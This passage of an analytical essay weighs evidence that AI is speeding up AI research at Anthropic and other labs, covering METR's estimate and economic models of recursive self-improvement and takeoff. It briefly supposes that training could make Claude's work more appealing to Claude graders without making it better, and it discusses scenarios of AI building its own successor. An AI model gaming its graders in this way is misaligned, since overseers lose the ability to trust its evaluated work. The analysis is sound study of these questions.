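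The grader's error rates may have changed. Song and colleagues found that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose the grader always passed real successes, but its pass rate for failures rose from 7.5% to 40% as the failures became more plausible. The measured success rate would then rise from 26% to 76% while the true rate rose from 20% to 60%, overstating the gain by 10 percentage points. An engineer who comes to trust Claude more may also read its work less closely and correct it less often, and the grader would count some of the uncorrected mistakes as successes. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in the kinds of tasks people bring to Claude can also move the figure.

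For the comparison of research steps, Anthropic used sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher investigated an open-ended problem with Claude, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track, showed various Claude models the session up to that moment, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

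These moments were all human missteps, so the 51% for Opus 4.5 is not impressive. About half the time, the grader didn't prefer the model's suggestion to a human choice that had taken the session in the wrong direction. The rise to 64% is more interesting, but with 129 moments, each figure could be off by 8 or 9 points in either direction.

Anthropic checked the grader for bias on another 127 moments, in which the researcher had already made a strong choice. The grader preferred the model's suggestion in only about 20% of them, so it doesn't simply favor whatever a model proposes. The check also allows a better comparison between models and researchers. If one decision in five were a detour and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the detours and 20% of the others would have the better idea about 29% of the time.

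The check can't rule out subtler biases. Information that the researcher's choice led to a detour may make the grader too likely to favor any alternative. Nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. When both ideas are reasonable, a Claude grader may also favor the one that sounds more like its own, as other models do when they grade their own answers.

Part of the evidence that Claude is improving therefore depends on Claude's judgment. If training made Claude's work more appealing to Claude graders without making it better, both scores would still rise.

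Anthropic reported no human check of either grader, though such checks could settle much of this with fairly little work. Researchers who took no part in the sessions could compare the 129 pairs of next steps without knowing which ones came from a model. At half an hour per pair, one person would need about eight working days. For the coding sessions, engineers could judge whether the work succeeded in random samples from the beginning and end of the six months. A sample of 100 recent sessions would estimate the current success rate to within about 8 percentage points, and comparing the engineers' verdicts with the grader's in both periods would show whether the grader's error rates had changed.

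### How much faster employees think they are

Self-reports don't rely on AI grading, but they have other weaknesses. The 4x estimate is the median from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to state the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

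Such estimates may be unreliable. In a 2025 trial described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, METR had 16 experienced programmers do real tasks and randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each one. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about surveys.

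In informal polls and interviews in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable unreleased model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The amount of code is easier to measure but also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's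 colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### METR's estimate

Faster work by employees matters here only if it leads to better models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to measure whether it does. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

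They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The companies' main public evidence that AI progress is accelerating is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one score per model. Anthropic adapted it from Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year now brings about as much progress as two years did earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models made the acceleration clearer. Anthropic's estimate before the newest of these models was about 1.7.

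The result depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The best models are also increasingly scoring near the top of Anthropic's benchmarks.

AI grading could affect this index too. The data METR saw included "rubric answers", so AI graders may have scored some of the benchmarks. But the index focuses on verifiable tasks, so the problem is smaller than for Anthropic's session grades.

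Detecting the acceleration is easier than working out how much of it AI caused. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. For example, if the pace doubled, AI would have added 80% of the old pace and everything else 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

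METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Most of the speedup came from AI assisting people. AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it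 was hard to say exactly how much.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for future visits, which gives it a reason to be tactful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics therefore question how well METR can act as a check on the company.

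METR openly differed from Anthropic on one point, whether AI had already doubled the company's rate of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the company's report had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

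### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI have disclosed

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, according to the technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely in September, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so needed a person to steer or contribute, and people checked every change before release.

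The finding rests partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, so it too relies on self-report. The company also has an index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.091 points per month before April 2026 and 0.118 per month afterwards. That 30% increase wasn't statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against a speedup. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric, a range that includes no change also includes a speedup of 60%. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

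Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. According to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026), the interview included no figure for the size of the effect, and Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee the process.

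OpenAI has made similarly broad statements. In June 2026 it reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and it says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Its internal data are more informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. Naam adds that Anthropic hasn't released data of the same detail and quality.

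### How all of these accounts could be true

These estimates are partly compatible. DeepMind's 30% matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 times. The two companies may also be at different stages, since METR's estimate includes unreleased models from as late as October. Google released three more Gemini models between Argon and Kavukcuoglu's interview, so AI's contribution could have grown after the safety report.

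A high rate of human involvement doesn't rule out a large speedup either. If an engineer spends one hour steering an agent through a change that would once have taken eight hours, the change counts toward DeepMind's 88% even though the engineer worked eight times as fast.

Nor does 12-fold productivity imply 12-fold progress. Suppose a project used to consist of 60% human work and 40% waiting for experiments, and AI speeds up only the work. By Amdahl's law, making the work 4 times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.8:

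$$\frac{1}{0.4+0.6/4}\approx1.8,\qquad \frac{1}{0.4+0.6/12}\approx2.2$$

Making it 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 2.2 times as fast. With these invented shares, employees' estimates could triple while the project got only about a fifth faster. The estimates may well be too high, but even if accurate, they are consistent with METR's figure.

The tasks also differ. METR's doubling is for well-specified tasks, while the companies' internal data cover work with unclear goals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar divide that METR found in its own tests in November. The models kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check, but were weaker on work that required judgment. Models also designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom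 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a grading task with no answer key. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace while people still made most of the difficult judgments, so the doubling alone is not evidence that AI graders can make them.

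## How better grading would change the speed of AI progress

How much a better grader could speed up research depends on how much of the work is checking. Suppose checking takes 30% of a lab's research time, and AI makes everything else 10 times faster while people still do the checking. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 37, with 30 days of checking and 7 days of everything else, so research goes 2.7 times as fast. If graders then make the checking 5 times faster, it takes 6 days instead of 30. The same work then takes 13 days in total, so research goes 7.7 times as fast as it did originally.

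The same grader would have helped the lab much less before AI sped up the other work. Checking 5 times faster would then have cut the 100 days only to 76, a speedup of 1.3.

This calculation assumes that the grader is as accurate as the people it replaces. When a grader accepts a wrong result, researchers waste days following it up. Suppose that 20% of results are right before checking, and that 90% of the results people accept are right. For the strict and lenient graders in the earlier filtering example, the share of accepted results that are right would be 71% and 24%. If follow-up work on a wrong result is worthless, useful progress is proportional to the lab's speed times this share.

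| Who checks | Speed of work | Accepted results that are right | Useful progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.7x | 90% | 2.7x |
| Strict grader | 7.7x | 71% | 6.0x |
| Lenient grader | 7.7x | 24% | 2.1x |

With the lenient grader, the lab processes nearly three times as many results as it did with human checkers but makes less progress. For the lab to make as much progress as it did with human checkers, at least 32% of the results a grader accepts would have to be correct.

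Errors do more damage when results build on each other. If a project depends on five earlier results, all five are right 59% of the time with human checkers but only 18% of the time with the strict grader. Useful progress then falls to 2.3x with the strict grader, below the 2.7x with human checkers. The lab could instead have people recheck only the results the strict grader accepts, about 27 of every 100. That would add 8 days and give a speed of 4.7x, with accuracy at least as high as before. Real losses would be smaller, because researchers notice some errors when a follow-up experiment fails.

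### When a speedup feeds itself

A lab that works 7.7 times as fast makes nearly eight years of progress in one, but its pace needn't keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues work out when it would. Their baseline model has five quantities:

- $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, training a model to a given level takes half as much computing power.
- $\dot A$ is the rate at which researchers improve $A$.
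- $L$ is human research labor.
- $T$ is the computing power used for training.
- $C$ is the capability of the AI models, which depends on $A$ and $T$.

An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. Acceleration sustains itself when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term is the self-feedback of algorithmic efficiency, or how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. The product describes the loop through AI capabilities, in which better algorithms make models more capable ($\varepsilon_{C,A}$) and more capable models help find better algorithms ($\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$).

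The threshold is one because the growth rate is $\dot A/A$, which rises only if $\dot A$ increases by a larger factor than $A$. Suppose efficiency $A$ doubles while $L$ and $T$ stay the same. If the sum is 0.8, $\dot A$ rises by a factor of 1.74, so the growth rate falls by 13%. If the sum is 1.2, $\dot A$ rises by a factor of 2.30, so the growth rate increases by 15%.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the self-feedback is well below one, so steady growth has required more and more research. Studies of AI software also estimate it to be below one. For AI progress to become self-sustaining, the loop through capabilities will probably have to supply the rest of the feedback.

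### The 15% threshold

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort $R$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The fraction is the return to research. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the economists set the fraction to 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores and define $C$ as the exponential of that index. This gives $\varepsilon_{C,A}\approx6.5$, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

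That leaves $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, which must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

The economists roughly estimate that each point raises productivity by about 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 is 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them 4 times as productive. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of 4 over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a factor of 10. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, but also that the gain per point is growing.

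Plausible changes to the inputs can reverse the result. In one estimate the economists list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. But the staff's estimate covers only their own work. If that work accounts for a third of research effort, the gain is about 3% per point, a fifth of what the original threshold requires. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

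Staff at Anthropic have since reported that a newer model doubled their productivity again. If all research effort also doubled, that would meet the 15% threshold as long as the new model scored less than about 4.5 points above the old one. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

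### Where a grader would enter

Cunningham and colleagues don't model grading separately, but they expect AI to help more where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. In their equations, a grader would mainly affect $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, the link from capability to research effort. If people have to check everything, a more capable model adds little research effort because its work has to wait for them.

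In the invented lab, checking takes 30 of the 37 days when people do it, so making everything else 1% faster speeds up research by only 0.19%. If checking also gets 1% faster, research speeds up by the full 1%.

A better grader speeds up research at first, but the feedback stays strong only if graders improve along with the models they grade. Once a grader has cut checking to 6 days, a 1% improvement in everything else speeds up research by 0.54%. If the grader then stops improving, this falls to 0.10% by the time everything else is 100 times as fast as it was at the start.

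Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts" that end when AI improves only some parts of a model's design, because the other parts then limit the model's overall progress. A part may also reach a ceiling. For example, a chip program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a related model with a more explicit place for grading. It compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research:

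$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost. The factor $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the share that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

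A better grader could raise $\chi$. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, $a$ is 3, $\sigma$ starts at 2 and $\chi$ starts at 0.5, so $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 0.75. Raising $\chi$ to 0.8 would bring $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$ to 1.2. Automating a lab completely doesn't guarantee a high $\chi$, since its results may still fail evaluation, and $\chi$ can be high in a lab full of people if they review AI work efficiently.

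Checking also takes time, which limits how fast the gains can grow. Let $\tau$ be the delay before an improvement leads to better research. Burtsev shows that small gains can't grow at a rate above $\ln(\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}})/\tau$, however much research a lab does. With $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}=1.2$ and a delay of half a year, they take at least 1.9 years to double. Faster grading would shorten the delay, but training the next model would still take time.

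*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, concludes that capability can't go to infinity by a certain date unless the time for each round of the improvement loop rapidly approaches zero. Infinitely many rounds fit into a year if they take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, but at most 52 fit if each takes at least a week. Growth can still be faster than exponential when rounds have a minimum length.

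Feedback can have a large effect even below the threshold. Burtsev simulates the time between broadly human-level AI and far superhuman AI. The gap is 72 years without feedback, 53 years with feedback that always stays below the threshold, and less than half a year with the strongest feedback. Nobody has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$, and Burtsev chose their values to show different kinds of behavior, so these results aren't forecasts. In every scenario, $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$ eventually falls below 1 as research gets harder, though a new scientific idea could raise it again.

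### The case for rapid acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in an influential 2025 report for Forethought that once AI can do all of AI research, better software could rapidly accelerate progress without more chips. More efficient software lets a lab run more or better AI researchers on the same hardware, which then improve the software further.

Suppose total research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues write as $\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}=1$. Acceleration then sustains itself if the return to research is above 1. Their rough estimate of that return is 1, so a small change in the data could move it above or below the threshold.

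In a second 2025 report, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such an acceleration would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They started from full automation, which includes judging ideas and results, so their estimates depend on AI already being able to grade research well and aren't evidence that it can.

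*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario, describes how this might happen. According to the summary in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI first automates coding and AI research. Within months, it creates training material for its successors and develops a way to learn from as little data as people need. It becomes superhuman soon afterwards. People who expect this think automating AI research will be relatively easy, because programs can check code and the experts already work at the AI companies. They also think learning from little data must be possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

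Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening." In May, he estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help.

Recent events support those who expect fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year, but METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved the Navier–Stokes problem three years later. He argues that AI research rewards the same combination of persistence and many small ideas that mathematics does.

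The comparison with mathematics is weakest on grading, since AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that acceleration has become self-sustaining, because the company was still adding computing power. Some skeptics say the company's spending on computing has grown faster than its models' capabilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

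### The case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026), who trains language models, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. Runaway improvement requires a loop that needs no outside input, gets stronger with each round and doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert expects each round to lose some efficiency, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents and computing power.

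AI agents are good at raising a single score, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers combine many ideas without making the model worse in other ways. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. A faster grader for a single score wouldn't help much with those last gains. A grader that could judge a whole model might, but it would have to weigh many kinds of quality that people find hard to compare.

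Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation in which staff contribute a third of research effort gave a similar shortfall, a factor of about 5. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of real research work. The company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none on its own.

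Such failure rates matter because research consists of many tasks in a row. A model that succeeds at each task 86% of the time would complete 20 in a row only about 5% of the time. If a grader caught every failure and the model could retry each failed task once, with an independent 86% chance of success, that figure would rise to 67%. If the grader caught only a quarter of the failures, as the lenient graders of programming feedback did, it would rise to about 10%. Better grading might therefore partly relieve the weakness Naam describes, provided the model can sometimes do the task. In the shadow evaluations, however, accurate criticism didn't lead the agents to better research.

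A company might instead run many more agents. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of agents solve many problems faster, but their advantage on harder problems quickly shrinks as the group grows. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time, and a perfect grader would find it. But if the model can't come up with the necessary idea, or all the agents make the same mistake, more attempts won't produce a correct answer for the grader to find.

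According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that AI progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and METR found more evidence of acceleration at Anthropic in November. These results weaken one part of the case for friction, Naam's observation in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. They don't contradict the argument about diminishing returns, since a lab can speed up for a time by putting much more effort into harder problems.

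### What a grader can't supply

Even with perfect grading, waiting for experiments would limit the speed of research. Suppose that in the invented lab, 20 of the original 100 days went to waiting for experiments, which AI doesn't speed up. Checking still falls from 30 days to 6, and the other 50 days of work fall to 5. The total is then 31 days, so research goes 3.2 times as fast instead of 7.7. Instant, flawless checking would raise this only to 4.0. If checking still took 6 days but the grader could tell in advance which half of the experiments to skip, research would go 4.8 times as fast, so predicting results could speed up research more than checking them quickly.

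Experiments already use most of the computing power at some companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows without more chips for their experiments, they will have to wait to test most of their ideas. It is uncertain how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

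Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with

$$C=\min(A,T)\cdot T$$

Once $A$ exceeds $T$, improving the algorithms does nothing until computing power grows. Even a perfect AI researcher would then have to wait for new data centers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026. But the evidence for this limit may partly reflect companies' priorities, since they expected more computing power each year and had little reason to seek methods that work best without it. Companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more chips, though this feedback is slower.

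Data may be the hardest limit to remove. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that much of what AI researchers and chipmakers know isn't written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough data, and the first attempt to train on it would fail. Many such delays could stretch a takeoff by several years.

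Companies that build practice tasks for AI models face a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre, whose company makes them for leading developers, says the work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it produces "slop". A grader could discard bad tasks, but it couldn't replace the expert who knows what a realistic attack on a computer system looks like.

Davidson replies that "the market economy will find a way." AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need much less of it. Reed answers that efficient learning doesn't help when the data don't exist, as with studies that nobody has run. Davidson's argument seems stronger for AI research, where a company can produce new data by running experiments on its own computers, and Reed's for skills that depend on years of results in the outside world, such as managing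 a company.

### Fast progress on verifiable tasks and broad progress

AI could therefore accelerate in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues split capability into a narrow kind, $C_1$, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad kind, $C_2$, which is useful in the wider economy. Only $C_1$ appears in the condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A}>1$$

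If this holds, algorithms improve faster and faster even if models get no better at, say, advising a hospital. For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must continue to improve it enough. The economists think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mostly on tasks that are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics.

Naam, who doubts that a runaway acceleration is near, also expects superhuman AI in these areas, where models can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers without waiting for people. Infobae reports that METR warned its estimate for Anthropic could overstate the real improvement because the estimate relies on such tasks.

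Whether better graders would turn narrow progress into broad progress depends on why the open-ended skills lag. If models are worse at research judgment mainly because training lacks a reliable reward for it, a good grader would provide that reward, and those skills might start to improve as quickly as coding has. If models lack the necessary experience, a good grader would help little. Patel seems to expect some of each, predicting that AI research will follow the same path as mathematics but that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every other field, as quoted in Transformer.

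A company could test this by having experts grade a model's open-ended work throughout training, spending as much as needed to make the grades reliable. If the model then improved about as fast as models do on verifiable tasks, poor grading had probably been slowing progress on open-ended work.
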